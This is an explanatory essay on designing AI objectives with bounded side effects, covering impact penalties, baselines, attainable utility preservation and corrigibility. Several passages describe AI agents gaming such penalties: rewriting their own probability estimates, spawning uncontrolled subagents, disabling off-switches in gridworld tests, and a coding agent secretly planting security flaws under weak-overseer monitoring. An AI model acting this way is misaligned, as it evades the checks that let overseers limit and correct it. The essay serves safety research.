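# Defining limits in space, time and causation for AI objectives with bounded effects

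## Why the effects of an action have no natural limit

Designers give an AI a bounded-effect objective when they want it to complete a task while changing little else. AI safety researchers worry that a very capable system could satisfy a narrow instruction in a drastic way. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that shutting down the internet would filter the spam out of one person's account, and that killing a patient would destroy her cancer cells. Designers could try to list everything the AI must not do, but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. A general limit on effects outside the task looks simpler, but to write one, designers have to decide which effects count as part of the task.

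### A cauldron to fill by 1pm

The standard illustration is the sorcerer's apprentice, from Goethe's poem and later Disney's film *Fantasia*. The apprentice enchants a broomstick to fetch water, cannot stop it, and ends up with a flood. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds a time limit and turns the story into a specification. The broomstick must fill a cauldron by 1pm, and a utility function U, the rule that scores outcomes, works like this:

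U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1pm, and U = 0 otherwise.

Filling the cauldron looks like a modest goal. The cauldron takes up a small region of space, nothing after 1pm affects the score, and the score cannot exceed 1, which a few buckets should be enough to reach. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk on the same example, Soares (2017) notes that the broom does not earn a point per bucket, so the scoring rule has no obvious reward for overfilling.

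But U contains no term for the workshop floor. A full cauldron scores 1 whether the workshop is dry or flooded, and it still scores 1 if the broomstick destroys the world at 1:05pm. As Arbital notes, nothing in the specification forbids the flood or the destruction. That alone doesn't give the broomstick a reason to do harm, and whether it would ever have one after 1pm is disputed. Before 1pm, it may well have a reason to keep pouring, since it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full.

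Arbital uses "task" for a goal that an agent can fully meet in a limited region and time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task goal, because one more paperclip, anywhere and at any date, always improves the score. Filling the cauldron comes much closer, and according to Arbital it qualifies once the broomstick also stops maximising and accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. But a task goal limits only what the agent must do to succeed, not what else it does along the way, so even this broomstick may flood the workshop, since a flood also meets the threshold.

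### What a designer might want to bound

A "bounded" AI can mean at least three things: an AI with limits on what its objective refers to, on what it changes, or on how much effort it spends.

The cauldron specification limits only what the objective refers to, which is one vessel before one o'clock. Stuart Russell, whom Soares quotes, explains that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only a few, it will often push the others to extreme values. Some of those variables may be things people care about. The broomstick's objective depends on a single variable, the water level at a certain time, so the floor, the well and the apprentice are all unconstrained. Narrowing the objective further would only leave more variables unconstrained.

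Conversely, an objective with no limits can have small effects if the machine pursuing it has limited abilities. A weak machine whose objective is to make as many paperclips as possible throughout the universe may do nothing more harmful than bend wire in a shed.

Soares also describes wanting a system to "not try too hard", even when it has plenty of resources. Effort is distinct from effects, though the two often increase together. A broomstick that spends the whole morning rechecking the water level works hard but changes almost nothing, while one that opens a sluice gate changes a great deal with a single push.

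Limits on what the agent changes are the hardest to define, though developers already ask for them in plain words. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models acting on a user's behalf are expected to fill in missing details autonomously "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". A side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. People know roughly what the phrase means, but turning it into a formula requires deciding which effects to count, and physics provides very little basis for that decision.

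### How far an effect reaches

No agent can obey a blunt rule to change nothing outside the workshop. A broomstick that lifts a bucket warms the air, sends sound through the wall and shifts a few kilograms of mass, which slightly alters the pull of gravity elsewhere. Walls cannot block this last effect. Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, stresses that nothing can shield against gravity as opposite charges can shield against electric forces. Standing still would also break the rule, because both action and inaction have repercussions that, in the words of Armstrong and Levinstein, "percolate through the future light-cone".

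The future light cone of an event is every place and time that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) equates this with everything the event could causally affect. Physics therefore sets a limit on an action's effects, but an extremely loose one. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second and crosses the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds. Suppose the broomstick lifts its first bucket at 12:50. By 1pm, 600 seconds later, its influence could have reached anything within about 180 million kilometres, including the whole Earth and the Sun, which is about 150 million kilometres away.

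Ord estimates that, given unlimited time, we could affect things up to 16.5 billion light years away, assuming the standard cosmological model. Even light that leaves here today will never reach galaxies beyond that distance, because space is expanding.

One might reply that nearly all of these influences are extremely faint. *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* (2010) makes a similar distinction in cosmology. It separates the absolute limit of causal influence from a much smaller "effective" domain, the region whose matter has made a significant difference to our surroundings. The paper is about past influences on our part of the universe, but a designer might hope to apply the same idea to the future and count only an action's significant effects, which would work if faint influences stayed faint.

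### How small differences grow

In a chaotic system they do not. Take two copies of such a system that differ at the start by a tiny amount δ₀. As Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, set out, the difference after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the copies separate. Rearranged, the formula gives the time a difference needs to reach some noticeable size Δ: about (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, a much fainter disturbance buys only a little more time. Dividing δ₀ by a million adds a fixed delay of about 14/λ, whatever its size was before.

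Palmer works through an extreme case, repeating a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry. A butterfly on a planet in the Andromeda galaxy moves a wing weighing a hundredth of a gram through one centimetre. Once the resulting change in gravity arrives here, it alters the direction of an air molecule by about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. A molecule in air travels roughly a thousand times its own radius between collisions. A slight error in direction therefore makes it strike the next molecule a little off the expected spot and rebound at a more wrong angle, so that each collision multiplies the error by about a thousand. The sums are then easy:

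- after 10 collisions the error is about 10⁻⁶⁰ radians;
- after 20 collisions it is about 10⁻³⁰;
- after 29 collisions it is about a thousandth of a radian, still less than a tenth of a degree;
- after 30 collisions it is about one radian, and the molecule could be heading anywhere.

Collisions are about a billionth of a second apart, so the whole process takes some 30 billionths of a second. The broomstick's effect needs fewer collisions than the butterfly's. If it moves a 10-kilogram bucket one metre, the same formulas give an initial error of about 10⁻³⁸ for a molecule 10,000 kilometres away, and the process takes only 13 collisions.

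Scrambled molecules take longer to alter the weather, a couple of weeks by Palmer's estimate, and the growth is not exponential throughout, because the formula holds only while the difference is tiny. In *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) traced this growth in a 1,000-second record of air speed from a wind tunnel. They searched the record for moments when the flow was in nearly the same state, then compared how it developed after each. The differences grew exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levelled off once the matched stretches were as different as any two picked at random. By then, the size of the difference no longer depended on how close the original match had been.

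How fast an error grows depends on the size of the atmospheric structure it affects. Granero Belinchon and colleagues cite doubling times of about five days for the large-scale circulation and a few minutes for structures the size of thunderstorms. In the physics-based weather models examined in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

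Valadão and colleagues show in a simplified model of turbulence that a disturbance confined to the smallest scales can shrink before it grows. Researchers also disagree about how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. The usual estimate is about two weeks, but Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge it in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. By adjusting the starting conditions fed to an AI weather model, they obtained forecasts for 2020 that kept some skill beyond 30 days. They do not claim that anyone could find such starting conditions in real time. Even if the limit is longer than two weeks, a designer would only have more time before small disturbances matter.

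Small actions can have large effects on human affairs, just as small disturbances can on the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The consequences of that breakfast are large by any measure, but Armstrong and Levinstein hold that it should not count as high impact, since many other trivial events could have swung such an election. I think most people would agree with them, which is a problem for any attempt to measure an action's impact simply by the size of its consequences.

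### Why counting affected variables fails

Every action affects every variable in its future light cone, at least slightly. This defeats an obvious way to formalise "change as little as possible", which is to describe the world as a long list of variables and penalise an action for each one it affects. All actions would receive the same maximum penalty, so their ranking would not change.

Suppose the broomstick is choosing between a careful plan with an expected score of 0.95 and a plan that floods the workshop, with an expected score of 0.99. The designers list a million variables and subtract 0.01 from a plan's score for each one it affects. Both plans affect all million variables, so both lose 10,000 points. The careful plan ends with −9,999.05 and the flooding plan with −9,999.01. The flooding plan still scores higher by 0.04, the same margin as with no penalty, and a larger penalty per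 variable would not change that.

The designers might exempt inaction from the penalty. With the penalty rate at 0.01, the broomstick now stays in its corner, because doing nothing scores zero and acting scores −9,999. If they lower the rate until acting scores above zero, it gets up and floods the workshop, because the penalty affects whether it acts but not how.

Measuring how far each variable moves, rather than only whether it moves, helps in cases like the workshop floor, where a spilled drop and a flood are clearly different amounts of water. It helps much less in chaotic systems. Once differences in the atmosphere stop growing, lifting one bucket has displaced the air molecules about as far as deliberately creating a storm would have. An agent already penalized for lifting the bucket could therefore steer the atmosphere toward a storm with no additional penalty.

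This failure could also stay hidden during testing, because the count depends on how finely the agent models the world. AI weather models show a similar dependence. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran several versions of Pangu-Weather and found that tiny disturbances grew slowly in the version that predicts in 24-hour steps, but grew fast in the version with one-hour steps, much as they do in physics-based models. The researchers trace the difference to coarse-graining, which here means leaving small scales, fast changes or whole variables out of the training data. If an AI used a similarly coarse model to predict the results of its own actions, it would find that most actions affect only a few variables, and the penalty would appear to work. With a finer model, the same AI would find that every action affects everything, so the penalty would stop restraining it just as it became more capable.

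Physics sets no usable limit on which effects of an action to count, so designers have to choose one, and they have proposed four ways to do it. The first is to subtract an impact penalty that grows as the world departs further from a baseline, such as what would happen if nobody switched the AI on. The second is to restrict the causal paths, the chains of cause and effect leading from an action to an outcome, through which the AI has any incentive to act. The third is to set a deadline after which nothing counts in the objective. The fourth is to let human judgement decide which changes matter, either case by case or through a model trained on people's verdicts.

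## Measuring effects against a world without the AI

An impact penalty relies on the everyday idea of an effect. Someone who carries an umbrella does not cause the rain, because it would have rained anyway. Similarly, an AI's effects are the differences between the world with the AI and the world as it would have been without it. The flood in the workshop is an effect of the broomstick, but the movement of the clock's hands is not, because they would have moved anyway.

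On this view, designers do not have to list the harms they fear or say what a good world looks like. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that limiting change is likely to limit harm too, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and a large change that nobody asked for is usually for the worse. People also agree more readily about the size of a change than about its value. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that enemies in a war would agree that an invasion is a momentous event. If designers overestimate an action's impact, the AI becomes less useful but not less safe.

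### An AI that might never have been switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein turn the idea into an objective:

U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, R is the impact penalty, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. The score u is meant to have a maximum that the AI can easily come close to, so that gains on the task cannot offset an ever larger impact. The cauldron score is suitable because it cannot exceed 1.

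To calculate R, the AI has to consider a world in which it never started. Armstrong and Levinstein make that world a real possibility by having the signal that switches the AI on travel along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that it does not. The baseline is what the world would probably be like given ¬X. The designers can make ¬X as unlikely as they like, because the chance of a flood given ¬X, for example, does not depend on how likely ¬X is.

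They also put the AI in a sealed box so that people cannot see whether it is on and do not react to its mere existence. The box is not meant to contain the AI.

The two worlds will never match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein use coarse-graining: they treat worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Their suggestions include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or even billions of variables, so varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to care about Io, or even measure it, since the AI only needs to estimate how its actions would change the odds. If V stands for one complete set of values for the variables, the penalty is the largest gap found for any V:

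R = max over V of |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|.

### An example with two variables

Suppose the list contains just two variables: whether the workshop floor is dry or wet at 1pm, and whether the well is full or low. The broomstick estimates these probabilities:

| State at 1pm | No broomstick (¬X) | Careful plan | Flooding plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor dry, well full | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Floor dry, well low | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
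| Floor wet, well full | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Floor wet, well low | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Largest gap from ¬X (R) | | 0.02 | 0.89 |

As before, the careful plan has an expected task score of 0.95 and the flooding plan 0.99. With μ = 1, the final scores are 0.93 for the careful plan, 0.10 for the flooding plan and 0 for doing nothing. The broomstick therefore picks the careful plan, which no penalty based on counting affected variables could make it do.

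The list deliberately omits the cauldron, because otherwise a full cauldron would count as a large departure from the baseline and the AI would be penalized for doing its task. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise leave out anything tied too closely to X. The list can include the whole county's electricity use, but not the AI's own.

With many variables, unlike with two, the formula can miss a large effect. Suppose the list contains the workshop floor and 39 other variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Any combination of values has a probability of at most about two in a trillion, with or without a flood. The flood moves all the probability from combinations with a dry floor to combinations with a wet one, but the largest single gap is about two trillionths, so R is almost zero. Adding up the gaps instead of taking the largest would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that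 "softer" versions of the maximum could work.

The choice of variables matters too. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that notices it has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. The list of variables therefore has to reflect what people care about, which brings back some of the value judgements that the approach was supposed to avoid.

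### Impact as detectability

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring impact by how easily someone could detect it later. If a person lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. To apply this to an AI, imagine an ideal reasoner who receives data about the world, say 50 years from now, in random pieces, and who tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. The measure is the smallest share ρ of the data at which the evidence is expected to favour one answer by more than ten to one:

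R = the smallest ρ at which the expected value of P(data|X) / P(data|¬X), or of its inverse, exceeds 10.

The reasoner would need only a tiny fraction of the data to detect an AI that covered the Earth with factories, but might need nearly all of it to detect one that filtered some spam. R as written therefore rises as impact falls, so subtracting μR would favour the factories. Designers would have to subtract something that shrinks as ρ grows, such as 1 − ρ. Even then, an undetectable effect could be harmful, since murdering the forgotten Londoner might have left no trace.

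### Judging an action by its predictable effects

Both measures compare probabilities rather than actual outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein use this to separate deliberate steering from accidents, such as the breakfast that swings an election. Beforehand, the AI can't predict whether apricots will help Alice or Bob, so Alice's chances are about even whether the AI is on or off, and the penalty is close to zero. If the AI served apricots because it had worked out that they would make Alice win, her chances given X would rise sharply, and so would the penalty.

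Naiff and Goel also favour predictable impact. People who talk about side effects usually mean effects that someone could have foreseen, which excludes cases such as lifting a finger, which can alter the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds and change who is born. Lindner and colleagues recommend averaging over all the disturbances that do not come from the agent, instead of comparing its behaviour with a single imagined course of events. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had built a penalty that way.

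Critics object that chaos still keeps the penalty from singling out deliberate harm. If the penalty compares actual courses of events, lifting a bucket is penalized as much as raising a storm. Comparing probabilities helps as long as the AI cannot foresee how lifting the bucket will affect the weather. An AI that forecasts well enough could foresee this, at least some days ahead, and ordinary movements would then carry heavy penalties again. Lindner and colleagues point out that the incentive to do nothing grows as the AI gets better at predicting. If designers respond by lowering the weight of the penalty until the AI acts, they also allow it to raise the storm. Making the AI a worse forecaster is not a sensible alternative, because it needs its forecasts to avoid side effects.

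Another worry is that an AI could avoid a penalty because it doesn't know exactly whom it will harm. Suppose it releases poison into a river that supplies a million people, knowing that the poison will kill 100 of them but not which ones. About 1,000 would have died that year anyway. Each person's risk of death rises from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, a difference in probability of 0.0001, so a penalty based on individual fates would barely change. The poisoning would show up in a variable for total deaths, because 100 extra deaths is about three times the normal random variation, but the designers would have had to think of including that variable.

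The AI also makes the predictions itself, so it could lower its penalty by predicting badly. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that rewrites the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They write that it "does not feel fully reassuring" to argue that an AI committed to low impact would take care to keep that part intact. Naiff and Goel think the incentive is stronger than the familiar one to tamper with a reward signal, because an agent that falsely believes its actions are harmless gets a good score and is also free to pursue its goals in the real world.

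### Three baselines and a vase

Machine learning researchers have studied impact penalties mostly in gridworlds, simple computer games where an agent moves around a board one square at a time. "Doing nothing" is easy to define there because it is one of the available moves. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. The paper compares three baselines. The problem with each can be illustrated with a vase on a conveyor belt that is carrying it towards an edge, where it will fall and break.

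The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Suppose a vase's owner is throwing it away, and the agent's task has nothing to do with the vase. If the vase breaks, the world will differ from the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by rescuing the vase. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish off before the customer can eat it.

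Using inaction from the start as the baseline avoids this problem. The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the unwanted vase breaks in that world too. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue the vase. It earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and then loses, say, one point for every step on which the vase is intact, because the vase is broken in the baseline. In a game of 20 steps, the agent scores highest by collecting its 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing the results of the task to get back to the baseline is called offsetting.

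Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a third baseline, inaction from the latest step. It compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. The penalty for rescuing the vase now applies only once, when the agent earns the reward. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, and the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

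This baseline can miss delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt breaks nothing at that step, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the fall. To catch the damage, the agent has to run a model of the world forward twice, once with the action followed by inaction and once with inaction throughout. The vase breaks only in the first run, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

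Even with these forward runs, the baseline removes good offsetting along with bad. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The forward run assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. Naiff and Goel suggest comparing short plans instead of single actions. The agent would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but no reason to undo work from long ago that people have come to rely on. Krakovna and others later kept offsetting but added a reward for leaving future tasks possible.

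Inaction is also not always safe. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car when the baseline is a crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. A small impact therefore means only that the agent did little beyond what inaction would have done, however bad that would have been.

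### The gridworld experiments

An obvious way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead, which measures how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0).

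N is the number of possible states. reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent is already in state s, decreases with the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to s, and is 0 if it can never get there. An agent that needs to move a box out of its way can push the box to the side or into a corner. It cannot restore the exact starting position in either case, but a box in a corner can never be moved again, so many more states become unreachable.

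Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents in three gridworlds, each for 10,000 rounds. With relative reachability in its standard form, where distant states count as harder to reach, the results were:

| Gridworld | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Takes the dish away | Safe | Safe |
| Vase to rescue | Safe | Puts the vase back | Safe |
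| Box in the way | Safe | Safe | Safe |

On a scale from 0 (the unsafe behaviour) to 1 (the best behaviour), agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi game, 0.98 in the vase game and 0 in the box game. The sushi and vase games therefore test for harms that an impact penalty can itself cause, and in both games a poor choice of baseline made agents behave worse than they did with no penalty.

The third baseline succeeded, but its success is limited. For each penalty in each game, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. Designers who had such a measure for the real world could give it to the AI and would not need an impact penalty. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

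### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it never actually pursues. Before each action, the agent checks how much the action would change its ability to achieve them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

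R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the task reward, λ plays the role of μ, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the extra goals.

Suppose there are two extra goals, and that after doing nothing the agent could score 10 on one and 6 on the other. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could score only 7 and 1. The scores change by a total of 3 + 5 = 8. Dividing by the scale of 16 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.34 points. Pushing the crate to the side leaves scores of 9 and 6, for a penalty of about 0.04. If both routes earn the same reward, the agent takes the side route, even though nobody has told it anything about crates.

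Surprisingly, the extra goals do not need to be meaningful. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, normally 30 at a time, and found that five were enough. They explain this by saying that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, so an agent that has wrecked its surroundings is worse at almost everything, including whatever its designers really wanted.

Researchers tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, and stopping a pallet unrelated to its task. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three tests. An agent that used attainable utility preservation and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five. A version without a model failed the off-switch test because it could not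 predict the delayed effects of disabling the switch.

The absolute value in the formula matters for that test because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down will soon be unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch raises its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty on lost abilities alone would not discourage this, and in the experiments the version with such a penalty did disable the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every change also discourages improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the third baseline but penalises only effects that the agent itself estimates to be negative, so the protection depends on those estimates being right.

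Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger and more chaotic games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Using a single random extra goal was enough to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in task performance. This is better evidence than the first gridworlds provided, since nobody built the games around one particular mistake. But the games are still far simpler than a setting where an agent can hire people, write software or build other agents.

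The penalty is particularly weak when the agent can create other agents. It covers only what the agent itself can achieve, so, as Naiff and Goel explain, the agent can get around a limit on gaining power by creating a subagent that it does not control. The subagent may become very powerful while the original agent's own abilities stay the same. A measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, does not have this loophole.

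Both kinds of penalty can also penalize a large harmless change more than a small harmful one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may switch from a reaction that gives off a lot of harmless oxygen to one that gives off a little poison. Changing the weight of the penalty does not help, because the plant either shuts down or keeps producing the poison. The designers could make the extra goals sensitive to poison, but then they would again be specifying which effects are bad.

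### Incentives to freeze the world

If an AI loses points whenever the world departs from a baseline, it can score higher by holding the world to that baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, this means preventing any change. If the baseline is what would have happened had the AI never acted, the AI has an incentive to force events to follow that course. An AI that cured cancer might then keep the death rate at its old level by other means. It might also make its programmers behave as though it had done nothing.

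The third baseline removes the reward for undoing past effects, but an agent that plans ahead may still have an incentive to make its future actions less disruptive. For example, if its every movement disturbs the weather, it could accept one large penalty now for building a system that controls the weather, so that its later penalties are smaller.

A long list of variables is supposed to prevent such schemes, because an AI could not take control of so much without disturbing something on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and then set every variable to whatever value it wanted, so they intend the penalty to stop the AI before it reaches that point. If the AI can get there while disturbing the variables only slightly, the penalty no longer restrains it.

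### Two agents that each look harmless

The baseline can also fail when it includes another agent. Suppose there are two broomsticks, and each will fill the cauldron if the other fails to start. Each expects the other to flood the workshop while doing the job. The first broomstick's baseline, the world without it, therefore contains a flood. If it floods the workshop, it changes nothing relative to that baseline, so its penalty is close to zero. Filling the cauldron carefully would earn it a larger penalty, because a dry floor departs from the baseline. The second broomstick reasons in the same way, so both calculate that a flood has no impact.

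A single AI can have the same problem. If the gas blocks the signal, the designers will probably just press the switch again, so the world without the AI contains the same AI a few minutes later. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise this and suggest making the AI disregard such attempts. They also propose making each AI indifferent to whether other AIs exist, but they call this a patch for one particular issue and do not rule out others.

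They even find a use for the effect. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI, Alice, supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and another, Bob, supplies the vertical one. Each calculates its impact assuming the other is off. The laser would miss with only one coordinate, so each AI can give its answer without expecting any large effect, and the two answers together let the laser deflect the asteroid. This works only while neither AI can observe that the other is on.

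### Choosing the weight

Everything so far assumes that the designers have found a good value for μ. This was easy in the two-variable example because the broomstick prefers the careful plan for any μ between about 0.05 and 47. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range may be very narrow, or may not exist. People may report and discuss whatever the AI does, and their reactions may affect economic policy or the future of AI research, so even a careful plan could have a large predicted impact.

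Suppose such reactions raise R for the careful plan from 0.02 to 0.86, while the flooding plan stays at 0.89. The gap between the two penalties is now too small to outweigh the flooding plan's slightly better task score. The broomstick does nothing if μ is above about 1.11 and floods the workshop if μ is lower, so no value of μ makes it choose the careful plan.

Designers would naturally start with a very high weight μ and lower it until the AI does something useful. In this case they would see a long period of inaction followed directly by a flood. Lindner and colleagues add that even where a safe range exists, designers who lower μ in fixed steps may skip it. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI may foresee long-term effects that its testers cannot, so the testers may wrongly believe they are in the safe range. Partly for these reasons, Armstrong and Levinstein also consider exempting the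 AI's messages from the penalty.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself during use. Their penalty has the same form as attainable utility preservation, but replaces the extra goals with scores from a panel of weaker AI overseers. After each action, the weight changes according to

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. The two balance when one action in twenty is harmful.

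They tried this on 300 software repair tasks, with a coding agent that was secretly instructed, about half the time, to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Without the penalty, flawed code got through in 55 per cent of tasks. With the penalty and a target of 5 per cent, it got through in 5.0 per cent. However, the agent's repair success rate fell from 29.0 to 14.3 per cent, barely above the 12.0 per cent it achieved by always submitting its quickest attempt, which was safe.

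Designers can tune the weight automatically where harm is frequent, visible and tolerable in small amounts. The method needs a baseline action known to be safe, and it learns from failures. Overman and Bayati accept that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which Armstrong and Levinstein set out to prevent.

### Ranking low impact above the task

Another response is to stop trading impact against the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, first released in 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing its task. "Corrigible" means that the agent lets people correct it or shut it down.

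The low-impact objective adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot observe the whole state of the world. Such an agent has only beliefs, so the penalty compares two sets of beliefs: what it expects after its action, and what it would expect if it did nothing at this step. For each of k extra measures uᵢ, it takes the difference between the two expected values, and then averages:

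Penalty = (1/k) × Σᵢ |E[uᵢ after doing nothing] − E[uᵢ after acting]|.

One of these measures could be the chance that the agent is switched off at the next step. Another could be whether its list of objectives is still intact.

Nayebi enforces the order of priority with weights. Suppose that task scores lie between −B and B, so no action can gain more than 2B on the task, and that any action with an impact has a penalty of at least c. If the low-impact weight is more than 2B/c times the task weight, no gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for an impact. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, the low-impact weight must be more than 200 times the task weight.

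Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game with a human who can switch the agent off, the best policy under these weights is always to wait for permission, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty. Another theorem covers many rounds and puts an upper limit on the probability of failure when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. These results are about a mathematical model, and Nayebi says they are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

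The ranking removes μ, but it depends on c, the smallest penalty that an action with an impact can have. In a world where every action affects everything slightly, c may be close to zero, which makes the required weight enormous. Nayebi suggests that designers either round every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed step or ignore any penalty below a threshold. Rounding keeps the weights manageable, but even the faintest effect then receives a penalty of a full step. Using a threshold lets the agent act, but designers must decide how much impact is too little to count.

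## Limiting the causal paths through which the AI acts

An impact penalty grows with the size of a change, so designers have to decide how much change is too much. On a rival view, how a change comes about matters more than its size. For example, a news app that gains a million readers through good reporting changes more than one that gains a thousand by making its readers angrier, but most people would object only to the second. On this view, designers should identify the causal paths they do not want an AI to exploit and ensure that it gains nothing by exploiting them. The AI may still cause large changes through other paths.

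### A goal confined to one room

The simplest version of the idea is to confine the AI's goal to one room, but its actions may still extend beyond that room. Filling the cauldron is such a goal. The water comes from a well fed by a stream, which a farmer uphill could divert. The apprentice might also come home early and take an axe to the broomstick. All of these can affect the water level at 1pm, so an agent that cares only about the cauldron still has a reason to control the stream, the farmer and the apprentice.

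A spatial limit on the goal therefore does not limit the means to a comparable area. The broomstick's actions outside the workshop can help only if their effects reach the cauldron by 1pm, but because effects can travel at up to the speed of light, the broomstick could still usefully act anywhere on Earth. If the goal is to keep the cauldron full for as long as possible, the region where its actions could help keeps growing.

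Some alignment researchers have proposed a stricter kind of locality, in which the AI should avoid affecting, reasoning about or optimising anything outside a chosen region of space and time. The region should exclude the user, other people, other capable AI systems and the AI's own hardware. A broomstick that followed these rules would never think about the apprentice, so it could not plan to stop him.

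The rules conflict, though. For example, a broomstick that never thinks about the village cannot notice that it is emptying the village well. Supporters of the proposal accept this, and advise designers to choose tasks on which the rules agree and to have the system stop and report an error when the rules conflict. They also intend the rules as guidance for designers, since some would be dangerous as goals for an AI. A system that obeyed all of them would probably do little useful work at first.

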